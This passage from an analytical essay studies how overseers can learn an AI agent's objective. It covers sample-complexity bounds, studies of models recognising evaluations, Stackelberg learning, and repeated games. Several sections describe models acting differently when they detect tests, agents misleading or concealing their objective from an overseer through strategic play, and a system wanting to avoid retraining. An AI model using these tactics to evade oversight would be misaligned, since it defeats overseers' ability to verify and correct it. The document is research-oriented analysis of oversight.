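The approximation works for small q because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − q) is about −q. If q is 1%, the overseer needs 299 observations. If q is one in a million, she needs about three million.

The formula also works in reverse. If the overseer has watched 10,000 random bookings and every one fits the lowest-price objective, she can be 95% confident that the agent departs from it in less than about 0.03% of bookings. She doesn't need a list of rival objectives for this. But a service with a million bookings a day could still have up to about 300 departures, and the formula puts no limit on how harmful each one is.

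One observation of a choice on which two objectives disagree is enough to identify the agent's objective only if the agent never makes mistakes. For a noisy agent, the KL divergence per random booking is the divergence in situations that separate the objectives, multiplied by q, the probability that a booking is such a situation. Distinguishing commission from low price as the objective took about 11 bookings when every customer had an informative menu, but it takes about 1,050 if only 1% of customers have one.

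An overseer can avoid the wait by building a menu that separates the two objectives, but only if she has thought of both. Otherwise she has to rely on ordinary bookings, which need to be a random sample of the situations she cares about. If the partner airline matches the cheapest fares only during a sale each November, she can't learn how the system books during the sale from three million bookings made between January and October.

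Rare situations are also likely to appear first in deployment. Ten thousand random tests have a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million situation, but if a service handles three million bookings a month, one will probably occur with a real customer in the first month.

### Agents that have stopped trying alternatives

An agent that has settled on one airline shows that it prefers that airline, but not by how much. An observer can learn more from how the agent tried the other airlines and gave them up while it was still learning. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) studied how much more in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, sees a payoff, and tries to find the option with the highest average payoff. In the inverse bandit problem, an observer sees the learner's choices but not the payoffs, and tries to estimate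 each option's average payoff.

Suppose that payoffs are 0 or 1, that all the averages lie between 1/4 and 3/4, and that the observer knows the average of the best option. Let N be the expected number of times the learner tries some worse option. Guo and colleagues proved that for every such problem there is another for which, whatever method the observer uses, her average error about that option is at least

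(1/16) × min(1/√N, 1)

in one of the two. The reason is simple. Even if she could see the payoffs, she would have only about N noisy samples of them.

Suppose a booking agent is choosing between two airlines, and a payoff of 1 means a booking turned out well by the agent's own objective. If it tries the worse airline 100 times, the lower bound on the observer's error is about 0.006. This bound is loose, since someone who averaged all 100 payoffs would typically be off by about 0.04. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, which matters more than the constant because reducing the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many tries.

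An observer can get close to this limit if she knows how the agent learns. Suppose it alternates between the two airlines and drops one for good when its average payoff has fallen far enough behind. In one rule that Guo and colleagues analyse, "far enough" after m tries of each airline is

2√(2 ln T/m)

where T is the total number of bookings. With T at 10,000, an agent that drops an airline after 400 tries of each must have seen a gap of about 0.43. If it took 1,600 tries, the gap was about 0.21. The observer never sees a payoff, but a larger gap would have led the agent to drop the airline sooner.

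The better the agent is at learning, the less its behaviour reveals. The agent loses some reward each time it tries the worse airline, and Guo and colleagues proved that, with two options, the observer's error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the total reward lost. Their simulations closely matched this result. For efficient learners, the number of times they try a worse option grows only with the logarithm of the number of bookings. The bound on the observer's error is therefore only about 30% lower with a record of a million bookings than with a record of a thousand.

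Exploration helps the observer only if it depends on the payoffs. An agent might book at random 10,000 times, then use whichever airline did better for the next 990,000 bookings. The observer learns which airline did better but not by how much, because the random bookings would have looked the same whatever the gap was.

A language model whose weights stay fixed after release did most of its exploring during training, so training records may contain evidence about its objective that deployment logs lack. Using those records would require a good model of how training changes behaviour, and the estimators of Guo and colleagues cover much simpler learners. If the observer knows the type of rule a learner follows but not the rule's constants, she can still work out the relative sizes of the gaps between the best option and the others, for example that one airline falls twice as far short of the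 best as another.

### What the agent believes about its options

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, published in October, try to recover the agent's current estimates instead of the true payoffs. They study agents that choose partly at random and pick an option more often when they consider it more likely to be the best. In their basic model, an agent chooses an option with probability

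p = v((μ − κ)/σ)

where μ is the agent's estimate of the option's average payoff, σ is its uncertainty about that estimate, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The function v is known and increasing, so the observer can run the calculation backwards to get μ = κ + σv⁻¹(p). The unknown κ cancels when she subtracts one option's estimate from another's. She can work out σ from the number of times the agent has tried each option, provided she knows its starting assumptions and the amount of noise in the payoffs.

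Suppose σ is 0.1 for both airlines and v is the cumulative normal distribution. If the agent books the first airline 70% of the time and the second 30%, v⁻¹(p) is 0.52 for the first and −0.52 for the second, and the agent believes the first is better by about 0.10.

This method becomes unreliable as the agent settles on one airline. When the agent books the second airline only 0.1% of the time, a small error in the observer's estimate of that frequency causes an error in the estimated gap about a hundred times as large as the same mistake would cause at 30%. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only choices made while the agent still picks both options fairly often. In their simulations, the share of such choices fell towards zero.

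The observer also needs to know the agent's probabilities, which a single choice doesn't reveal. One solution is to watch an agent that updates its estimates only occasionally and count its choices between updates.

The agent's estimates can be wrong. If its first few bookings with an airline went badly, it may rarely try that airline again and never learn that those results were bad luck. Its estimates explain its current behaviour, but an overseer who mistook them for its objective would conclude that the agent aims to avoid the airline.

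### When a test cannot separate two objectives

The overseer can try to fill gaps in the record by testing, but tests help only if they reveal how the system behaves elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a theorem about when they don't. It makes three assumptions:

1. The overseer sees behaviour only in a limited set of test situations.
2. The system's behaviour may depend on signs that it is in a test.
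3. Two hypotheses about the system predict the same behaviour throughout the test and different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no analysis of the test results can separate the two hypotheses. The probability of a test record depends on the inputs, which the test determines, and on the system's actions, which have the same probabilities under both hypotheses. Each record is therefore as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, and repeating the test never changes the odds between them.

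The third assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. The second is unnecessary, since any two hypotheses that agree on the tests and differ elsewhere would be enough for the proof. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem "illustrative" and says it is not a universal impossibility result. Its practical relevance depends on whether real systems satisfy its assumptions.

If a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, an overseer can draw test cases at random from ordinary work and use the 3/q rule to put an upper limit on how often it departs from her hypothesis. But if its behaviour depends on signs of testing, even 10,000 clean results give her an upper limit only for cases where those signs are present.

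Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Every test layout has guardrails, but only half the layouts in deployment do. One agent always avoids the lava. Another avoids it where there are guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. An agent that had simply learned to navigate by the guardrails would show the same pattern as the second, without any intent to deceive.

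He also trained a small language model to give one label when told it was in a test and another when told it was deployed. It gave the right label every time on new prompts, but only 15.9% of the time when he reworded the instructions. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, but it is weak evidence about models that weren't trained to behave this way.

A second result in the same paper is more useful to someone designing tests. Let I be the information that everything the system can see gives about whether it is in a test, measured with natural logarithms, so that one bit is about 0.69. Let V be the largest difference between tests and deployment in the probability of any kind of behaviour. Then

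V ≤ √(2I)

If the system can always tell tests from real use, I is 0.69 nats and the formula sets no limit on the difference, because its right-hand side is above 1. To keep the difference within 10 percentage points, the overseer needs I to be at most 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits. To keep it within 1 point, she needs I to be at most a hundredth of that. The guarantee is therefore not worth much unless tests are almost indistinguishable from real use.

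### How often do models recognise tests?

Current models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked about where each one came from. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best within its family. Needham and colleagues (2025) used a different collection and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

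Behaviour could differ a lot between tests and real use even though the scores are imperfect. If the best possible detector scored A, the difference could be at most 2A − 1, which is 78 percentage points for a score of 0.89.

These scores depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, and that 11% of the variation in ratings of real transcripts came from which model wrote them. They treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly.

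Researchers also count how often models say, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared a safety test with similar real coding work. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for such statements when six open models answered questions designed to test honesty.

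| Models | Setting | Runs in which the model mentioned a test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo Research's tests for scheming | Up to a third | Li and colleagues |
| Six models in OpenAI's study | Safety test | 57.0–83.7% | Infobae |
| The same six models | Similar real work | 4.6–23.5% | Infobae |
| Six open models | Honesty questions | 0.2–6.1%, including ambiguous hints | Heidari and colleagues |

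Low rates are common elsewhere too. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports an extremely low rate for frontier models, but warns that they may notice a test without mentioning it. The rates can change quickly. Anthropic's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training, and *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the US level within a few months.

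A model's output may be a poor guide to what it has detected. Heidari and colleagues looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished an AI evaluator from a real user. In all six models, at least one layer separated test questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet the strength of this pattern barely predicted whether the model mentioned a test, and all correlations were below 0.19. Test questions and real chats also differ in topic and style, so the pattern may partly reflect those differences.

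### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The evidence is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Telling Fable 5.2 that the task was a test of its behaviour cut the share of runs in which it took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers only one task. Telling a model that it is being tested also differs from letting it work that out for itself.

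In OpenAI's study, by contrast, the tests made the models look worse. All six models respected warnings less often in the safety test than in similar real work, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, though according to Infobae the researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately. What the models thought the test was for seems to have mattered. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. An overseer therefore can't correct for models recognising tests just by assuming that they behave worse in real work.

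Altering the model's written reasoning is a more direct way to look for an effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two such experiments with different results. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing reasoning about being in a test. Knecht and colleagues found that similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. The experiments measured different behaviours, so both results may be right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. So a high recognition score is a reason to check for changes in behaviour, but doesn't show that there are any.

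The uncertainty alone can make a test unusable. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would be unreliable.

### Evidence from outside the test

The theorem applies only while the overseer's evidence comes from the tests, so she could observe real use instead. She would then be observing the behaviour she wants to know about, and OpenAI's study shows that the comparison is practical for a company with access to its own logs. But any failures she finds this way will have affected real users, and the 3/q rule still applies to behaviour that appears only in rare situations. She also has to judge what the system should have done, which the designer of a test usually knows in advance.

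Overseers can also make tests resemble real use. In 2025, Williams and colleagues proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages in this way, the model that had written the original conversation still affected how much the conversation looked like a test. OpenAI warns that simulated tools can give inconsistent results, and that a setting that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

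Santos-Grueiro concludes that restoring verifiability would require information beyond inputs and outputs. His theorem doesn't support a claim that strong, because behaviour in real use also consists of inputs and outputs, and it can separate hypotheses that no test in his fixed set can. Internal access does offer something that real use doesn't, because two systems that behave identically in a test may still differ inside. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. They could check whether the adjustment had worked because they had trained the model to have this difference. An overseer of an ordinary model has no known difference to check against, and she usually can't access the internals of a commercial model either.

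## What if the system acts with the overseer's learning in mind?

A strategic system may reveal more about its objective than usual because it wants the overseer to understand it, or less because she would use the knowledge against it. Game theorists have studied such behaviour since the 1960s, mostly with people, companies and governments in mind. Their results range from fast learning to none at all, depending mainly on how far ahead the system looks and how the overseer will use what she learns.

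### Learning from a short-sighted system

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then picks its best response. The strategy can be random, such as auditing a random 30% of bookings, as long as the leader keeps to the announced percentages. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) gives a small example, in which each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

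| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader does better playing up whatever the follower does, so the follower plays left and the leader gets 2. If she commits to down first, the follower plays right and she gets 3. If she commits to tossing a fair coin between up and down, the follower is indifferent between left and right, and she gets 3.5 on average if it plays right. This is her Stackelberg value, the best payoff she can secure by committing first when the follower then plays its best response.

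To find the best commitment, the leader has to know the follower's payoffs, and she can learn these from its responses. Suppose the overseer can audit either long-haul or short-haul bookings each day, and the booking agent makes one commission-paying booking a day. It loses the commission if she audits that kind of booking. A long-haul commission is worth *r* times as much to the agent as a short-haul one, and the overseer doesn't know *r*. If she audits long-haul bookings with probability *p*, the agent expects *r*(1 − *p*) from a long-haul booking and *p* from a short-haul one. It therefore goes long-haul when *r* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). If *r* is really 2, four days might go like this:

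| Chance of a long-haul audit | Agent's choice | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Long-haul | *r* is above 1 |
| 3/4 | Short-haul | *r* is below 3 |
| 5/8 | Long-haul | *r* is above 1.67 |
| 11/16 | Short-haul | *r* is below 2.2 |

The same reasoning works with more actions. If the leader plays each action *i* with probability *p_i* and the follower responds with *j*, then for every alternative *k*

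Σ *p_i* (*u*(*i*, *j*) − *u*(*i*, *k*)) ≥ 0

where *u* is the follower's payoff. Each response rules out all the payoffs that break one of these inequalities. The method of Letchford and colleagues looks for two leader strategies that produce different responses and halves the distance between them until it reaches a point where the follower is indifferent. Enough of these points fix the whole boundary between two responses. Once the leader knows all the boundaries, she can calculate her best commitment without learning anything more about the follower.

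The number of responses needed is of order

(*k* log *k*)/ε + *dk*²*L*

where *d* and *k* are the numbers of leader and follower actions, *L* is the precision in binary digits, and ε is the smallest share of the leader's possible strategies that produces any response she cares about. With five actions each, 20 digits and an ε of 1%, this gives about 3,300, ignoring constants. If one important response occurs for only a millionth of her strategies, it gives about 8 million, because, as with rarely accepted offers, she must first find that response by chance.

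In the worst case, no method avoids this kind of explosion. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that the number of responses must sometimes grow exponentially with the number of the leader's or the follower's actions. The picture is better in security games, where a defender spreads her resources over *n* targets and an attacker picks one. The number of possible schedules can be astronomical, but the attacker cares only about how likely each target is to be protected. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, used this to bring the number of responses down to order

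*n*^6.5 (log(*n*/εδ) + *L*)

where ε is now the permitted loss in the defender's payoff and δ the permitted risk of failure. For ten targets the first factor alone is about 3 million, so this is a proof that the growth is manageable rather than a practical recipe. Later work cut the dependence on *n* to *n*³ and then, apart from logarithmic factors, to *n* itself.

Noise can help here too, as it did with a single agent. According to *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022), a leader with *m* actions can recover the payoffs of a noisily rational follower from the follower's full response probabilities to only *m* of the leader's strategies, however many actions the follower has.

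All these methods work only if the follower ignores the future. Letchford and colleagues imagine a new follower in every round, so that none has a reason to mislead the leader. A language model that starts each conversation with no memory of the others looks like a series of new followers. But if its objective covers what happens in other conversations, its copies may behave like one patient player.

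### What patience changes

A patient agent may accept a loss today to influence what the overseer does tomorrow. In the audit example, an agent that books short-haul when the two audits are equally likely gives up half a short-haul commission that day. If the overseer concludes that *r* is below 1 and moves her audits to short-haul bookings, the agent can later earn many times what it gave up.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, showed that the leader can weaken this incentive by reacting slowly. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the value of a payoff by γ for each round it has to wait, perhaps because it may not be around to collect it. If its action today can't affect the leader's behaviour for *D* rounds, then the most it can gain by misleading her is

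γ^*D* + γ^(*D*+1) + … = γ^*D*/(1 − γ)

so it will never give up more than that in the present. The delay needed to keep this limit down to 0.01 rises quickly with patience.

| Discount factor γ | Rounds of delay needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 917 |
| 0.999 | about 11,500 |
| 1 | no delay is enough |

The overseer then has to learn from responses that are only nearly the best for the agent. These are still reliable except close to a boundary, where the agent loses almost nothing by giving the wrong response. In the audit example, if a long-haul commission is worth 1 and a short-haul one 0.5, an agent willing to give up at most 0.01 can mislead the overseer only when the chance of a long-haul audit is between about 66% and 67.3%. She can still locate the tipping point of two thirds fairly accurately if her method tolerates wrong answers in that narrow band. An ordinary halving search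 does not, because a single wrong answer can make it permanently discard the half that contains the tipping point.

A simple way to create the delay is to run *D* separate copies of the learning method in rotation, so that each copy waits *D* rounds between its own observations. This can multiply the loss incurred while learning by *D*. Haghtalab and colleagues found that collecting responses in batches works better, and that in several settings the delay then adds to the loss instead of multiplying it.

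The agent must also believe that the overseer will wait 917 rounds before intervening. If she sees serious harm, she will want to intervene at once, and an agent that expects this has no reason to treat its actions as harmless to its future. She may also do more than set a new audit schedule. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that developers can change an AI system's objective in response to its actions, which economic models of communication rarely allow. A system that knows it is in training may want to avoid being changed, and the agenda lists the consequences of this as an open problem.

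### Two repeated games with opposite answers

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied an even less favourable case in the 1960s, in work for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They later published it with Richard Stearns as *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995). Two players play the same game repeatedly, but only one of them knows which of two possible games it is. Whatever one wins the other loses, and neither discounts the future. The uninformed player sees all the actions but not her payoffs.

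Suppose the booking agent favours either airline A or airline B, and the overseer considers the two equally likely. Each day the agent books one of the airlines and she audits one of them. The agent gains 1 if it books its favourite while she audits the other airline, and nothing otherwise. With the agent's bookings in the rows (A, then B) and the overseer's audits in the columns (B, then A), its payoffs are

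[[1, 0], [0, 0]] if it favours A, and [[0, 0], [0, 1]] if it favours B.

If the agent books its favourite airline every day, the overseer learns its objective from the first booking and audits that airline from then on, so the agent earns nothing more. If it instead picks an airline at random every day, with equal chances, its bookings are equally likely under both objectives. The overseer's odds then never change, even after a million days of perfect records, and the agent earns an average of 1/4 a day across the two objectives, whatever she does. Aumann and Maschler's theorem implies that the agent can't do better in the long run.

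The agent has an incentive to hide its favourite airline because the game repeats. In a one-day game, it would book its favourite, the overseer would have to guess which airline to audit, and the agent would earn 1/2.

If the signs are reversed, the agent loses 1 wherever it gained 1 before. An agent that favours A under the old payoffs can now avoid every loss by always booking B, and the other kind of agent can do so by always booking A. Either choice reveals the objective immediately, but the overseer can't use this knowledge to hurt the agent. If the agent booked at random instead, it would lose an average of 1/4 a day. The two players' interests are completely opposed in both games, so an overseer can't tell from a conflict of interests alone whether the system will hide its objective.

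### The concavity rule

Aumann and Maschler found a general rule that covers both games. Let *p* be the overseer's probability that the agent favours A. Let *u*(*p*) be the value to the agent of a single round in which it has to ignore what it knows. In the audit game the average payoffs are then *p* and 1 − *p* on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, which gives *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*). The agent's best long-run average payoff is

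cav *u*(*p*)

which means the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. A concave function is one where a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph.

This is because the agent can use its first few actions to move the overseer's belief. If those actions depend partly on its objective, her belief will move to one of several new probabilities, which average to *p* by Bayes' rule. The agent then reveals nothing more and earns *u* at whichever probability she has reached. On a graph of *u*, its average payoff lies on the straight line between the points for those probabilities, and the agent chooses the probabilities that make this line highest at *p*.

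In the audit game, *u* is shaped like a hill that peaks at 1/4. Every such line lies below it, so revealing anything would leave the agent worse off. With the signs reversed, *u* is shaped like a valley, and the best line runs from 0 to 1, the two points where the overseer is certain.

The system can also do best by revealing only part of what it knows. In a standard example, the system knows the state and has two actions, while the overseer doesn't know the state and has three. The system's payoffs are [[4, 0, 2], [4, 0, −2]] in the first state and [[0, 4, −2], [0, 4, 2]] in the second. When the states are equally likely, the system earns 0 by hiding everything or by revealing everything. It can earn 1 by choosing an action at random in the first round and repeating it forever, if it chooses its first action with probability 3/4 in the first state and 1/4 in the second. The first round raises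 the overseer's confidence about the state from 50% to 75%, and later rounds don't change this, so her chance of being wrong stays at one in four.

The rule assumes that the informed player knows exactly how the overseer will interpret its actions and can carry out the best plan. A real system may meet neither condition. The rule also assumes that the overseer has no evidence about the state other than those actions.

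### Learning the game without gaining from it

Few overseers are in a pure contest with their AI systems, so results for games where both sides can gain are more relevant. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies such games between two equally far-sighted players. The game is drawn at random from a known list and repeated for many rounds. Player 1 knows which game it is, while Player 2 has at most an imperfect clue. Before play begins, each player chooses an algorithm that determines her actions from what she has seen so far. A pair of algorithms is in equilibrium if neither player could raise her long-run average payoff by switching to another.

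By their Theorem 3.1, any list of games has an equilibrium in which the informed player gets her Stackelberg value, whichever game Nature draws. She plays her best commitment in every round. The other player uses a "no-swap-regret" algorithm, meaning that, in hindsight, replacing every use of one action with another would not have noticeably improved its average payoff. The algorithm needs no knowledge of the game and learns to best-respond to a fixed strategy. Earlier research had shown that no opponent can get more than her Stackelberg value against it in the long run, so the informed player has no reason to play differently.

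The uninformed player has no such assurance. For some lists of games, no equilibrium gives her the average of her Stackelberg values (Theorem 3.2). The proof uses two equally likely games, which can be read as two possible objectives of an AI agent. The overseer chooses between loose and tight rules, and the agent chooses between actions A and B. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff, and the second is the overseer's.

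| | Loose rules | Tight rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn agent, action A | 16, 1 | 16, −32 |
| Stubborn agent, action B | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Flexible agent, action A | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| Flexible agent, action B | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

The overseer's payoffs are the same for both agents, so she can't learn from them which one she has. If she knew it was stubborn, she would choose loose rules and get 1, because a stubborn agent takes action A under either set of rules and she would lose 32 under tight ones. If she knew it was flexible, she would choose tight rules, the agent would switch to B, and she would get 2. These two payoffs are her Stackelberg values, and they average 1.5.

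She can't reach that average by watching the agent. The argument for an overseer with no clue runs as follows:

1. In equilibrium, a stubborn agent can spend at most about an eighth of the rounds on action B under tight rules. Otherwise it would do better by always choosing A.
2. A stubborn agent can also face tight rules while playing A in at most about an eighth of the rounds. Otherwise the overseer's losses would be so heavy that she would do better with loose rules throughout.
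3. To average 1.5, she must therefore get her 2 from the flexible agent in at least seven eighths of the rounds. Such an agent earns at most about 0.21 per round.
4. If the flexible agent copied the stubborn one, it would face loose rules at least three quarters of the time and earn at least 0.675. It would therefore switch to copying, so the original pair of algorithms was not an equilibrium.

The overseer can still get 1 per round by sticking to loose rules, so in this example she loses at most half a point through her ignorance. The theorem also covers an overseer with a good clue, but the proof then needs more extreme payoffs. If the clue reveals the agent's objective 99% of the time and is otherwise a random guess, the stubborn agent's 16 becomes about 3,200 and the overseer's loss of 32 becomes about 6,400. The result shows that some such games exist, but a given overseer's game may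 not be one of them.

The uninformed player can sometimes learn which game she is in and still not get her Stackelberg value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues built larger versions of the two games where this happens. In an equilibrium of these games, the informed player plays her best commitment and the uninformed player gradually finds her best response. Because that response differs between the games, she can tell which game she is in from the response she settles on. But if her algorithm had used this knowledge to get her Stackelberg value, the informed player would have chosen different actions from the start, and the uninformed player would never have learned which game she was in.

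The outcome changes if the uninformed player's evidence doesn't depend on the other player's choices. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that if outside signals eventually make her certain of which game is being played, there is an equilibrium in which she gets her full Stackelberg value in every game. An overseer might get such signals from training records or a system's internals, as long as the system can't influence that evidence. Signals that leave some uncertainty are not enough in general, by Theorem 3.2.

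### When both sides are uncertain

An AI system may also be unsure about the game, including what the overseer wants or how its own objective applies to a new task. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that the player who starts out knowing more can then lose that advantage. In one of their examples, an action by player 2 pays her between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other, whatever player 1 does, so she can find out which game it is by taking that action once. Player 1's payoffs are identical in both games, so she learns nothing from them, even if she began with a better clue. They also proved that when neither player is fully informed, either one may be unable to get her average Stackelberg value, depending on the list of games.

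Uncertainty on both sides causes trouble even if the system and its overseer want the same thing. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that can detect when a shelf is about to give way, which its human operator cannot. The robot can go ahead with a fast retrieval or ask her to check it. The retrieval is worth 430 on a sound shelf and −840 on a damaged one, and she believes that 30% of shelves are damaged. By her estimate, the retrieval is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or 49, on average, so she would approve it even if the robot asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100. The robot predicts that she would approve anyway, so it goes ahead without asking, and the stack falls.

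If the operator and the robot both understood a request as a sign of danger, she would stop the retrieval, and the average result would improve by 96, even allowing for the robot's uncertainty about her priorities. The robot does not stay silent to hide anything. Tong shows that repeated rounds can help because the operator learns from outcomes and starts treating requests as warnings, though her response comes one round late.

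### A limit on prediction errors

Reputation theory is more encouraging for overseers who want to predict what a system does, but not why. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who give some initial probability to each other's true strategies eventually predict them accurately. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had already used related reasoning to show how a patient player builds a reputation, since someone who keeps acting the same way can surprise opponents only a limited number of times. In 2011 Olivier Gossner gave a short derivation of this result based on KL divergence.

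Here a strategy is a complete plan for how the system acts after every possible history, so it includes everything the system does to influence the overseer. Suppose her prior gives the true strategy a probability of μ. Each day she uses Bayes' rule to predict the system's next action, and her error is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and her predicted ones. Then

expected total error over all days ≤ ln(1/μ)

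The overseer's overall probability for any record of behaviour is at least μ times the probability that the true strategy gives it. The true strategy can therefore make a record at most 1/μ times as likely as she thought, and the logarithm of that ratio is at most ln(1/μ). The expected value of this logarithm equals the expected total of her daily errors, so that total can't exceed ln(1/μ) however long she watches.

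If μ is 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 6.9 nats, or 10 bits, which is the information needed to pick one candidate out of 1,000. The expected number of days with an error above 0.1 is then at most about 69. An error of 0.1 is roughly that of predicting 50% when the true probability is 72%. If μ is one in a billion, the maximum rises only to about 207 days.

This result is consistent with Aumann and Maschler. An overseer in the audit game can correctly predict that the agent will book each airline half the time. She then makes no errors by this measure but never learns which airline the agent favours. The result is also consistent with Theorem 3.2, because accurate predictions need not lead to a better payoff.

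The bound is much less reassuring when one day's behaviour can be disastrous. Suppose the overseer gives a probability of 0.999 to a strategy that always behaves well and 0.001 to one that behaves well for 999 days and then does something disastrous. If the system follows the second strategy, her error is zero for 999 days and her beliefs don't change, because both strategies predict the same behaviour. On day 1,000 she gives the disaster a probability of 0.001, so her error is ln 1,000, or 6.9, which is the total the bound allows across all days. Under the theorem, this counts as a single error, however much damage it does. Like the earlier limit on surprises, the theorem doesn't determine when the error will come.

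The bound also holds only if the true strategy is among those she considers. If μ is zero, her errors can continue indefinitely. She can consider many possible days on which the system might change its behaviour, but each then gets little probability, so she will rarely expect the change on the day it happens. Limiting what the system can do on any one day may protect her better than trying to predict when it will change.

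### Changing the incentives

An overseer can try to give a system incentives to reveal its objective, instead of working around its incentives to hide it. Economists call this mechanism design. Suppose she offers the booking agent a choice between the full catalogue with all commission removed and a short approved list on which commission still counts. The value to the agent of a month under each arrangement depends on its objective.

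| | Full catalogue, no commission | Approved list, with commission |
|---|---|---|
| Thrifty agent | 10 | 6 |
| Commission-seeking agent | 2 | 5 |

Each agent picks the arrangement it prefers, and the choice reveals its objective. But suppose the overseer plans to replace, after a month, any agent that picks the approved list. A commission-seeking agent that would otherwise stay for three months or more will then pick the catalogue, because three months at 2 is worth more than one month at 5. The overseer therefore has to commit to not replacing agents for picking the list. She also has to let a commission-seeking agent keep at least as much as it could get by posing as a thrifty one. Economists call this payment for private knowledge an information rent.

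Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris developed a mechanism-design framework for AI agents in 2026. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) describes it as its closest starting point. In the framework, an AI agent may know more than its designer about its own alignment, capabilities, knowledge and beliefs. The agent still chooses its own action after reporting to the designer, so the designer has to give it incentives both to report honestly and to follow instructions afterwards. This goes further than the tests in which an overseer assumes truthful answers.

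Their framework also uses the fact that an agent can hide an ability it has but can't demonstrate one it lacks. The designer therefore only has to discourage agents from understating their abilities. There is no obvious similar limit on faking objectives, since a system with almost any objective might be able to act for a while as if it had a harmless one.

Their model covers a single exchange. Tian extends it to a long relationship in which the agent's objective, abilities and beliefs can change, and the designer can adjust its permissions, its rewards and the monitoring evidence she uses. He proves that the designer loses nothing by considering only mechanisms in which the agent's best choice at every stage is to report truthfully and follow instructions. Checking that a mechanism meets this condition is harder than checking honesty and obedience separately, because the agent could combine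 a false report with an action that lets it benefit from the lie.

Tian also finds that better monitoring gives the designer more options, but that it isn't always best for her to tell the agent everything she has observed. In one worked model, the distortion caused by the agent's initial private information shrinks steadily over time, but the distortion caused by its hidden actions need not, because that depends on whether the agent has enough reason to follow instructions at that moment. Tian suggests that this is an economic argument for granting autonomy or computing power in stages, though not necessarily for granting more at every stage.

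These results assume that the designer can commit to a long-term plan and knows how likely each kind of agent is. Tian's sharpest results also need the agent to value rewards much like money. Computing power or access to tools might serve as a reward for an AI system, but how much the system values them, if at all, depends on the objective the overseer is trying to discover.

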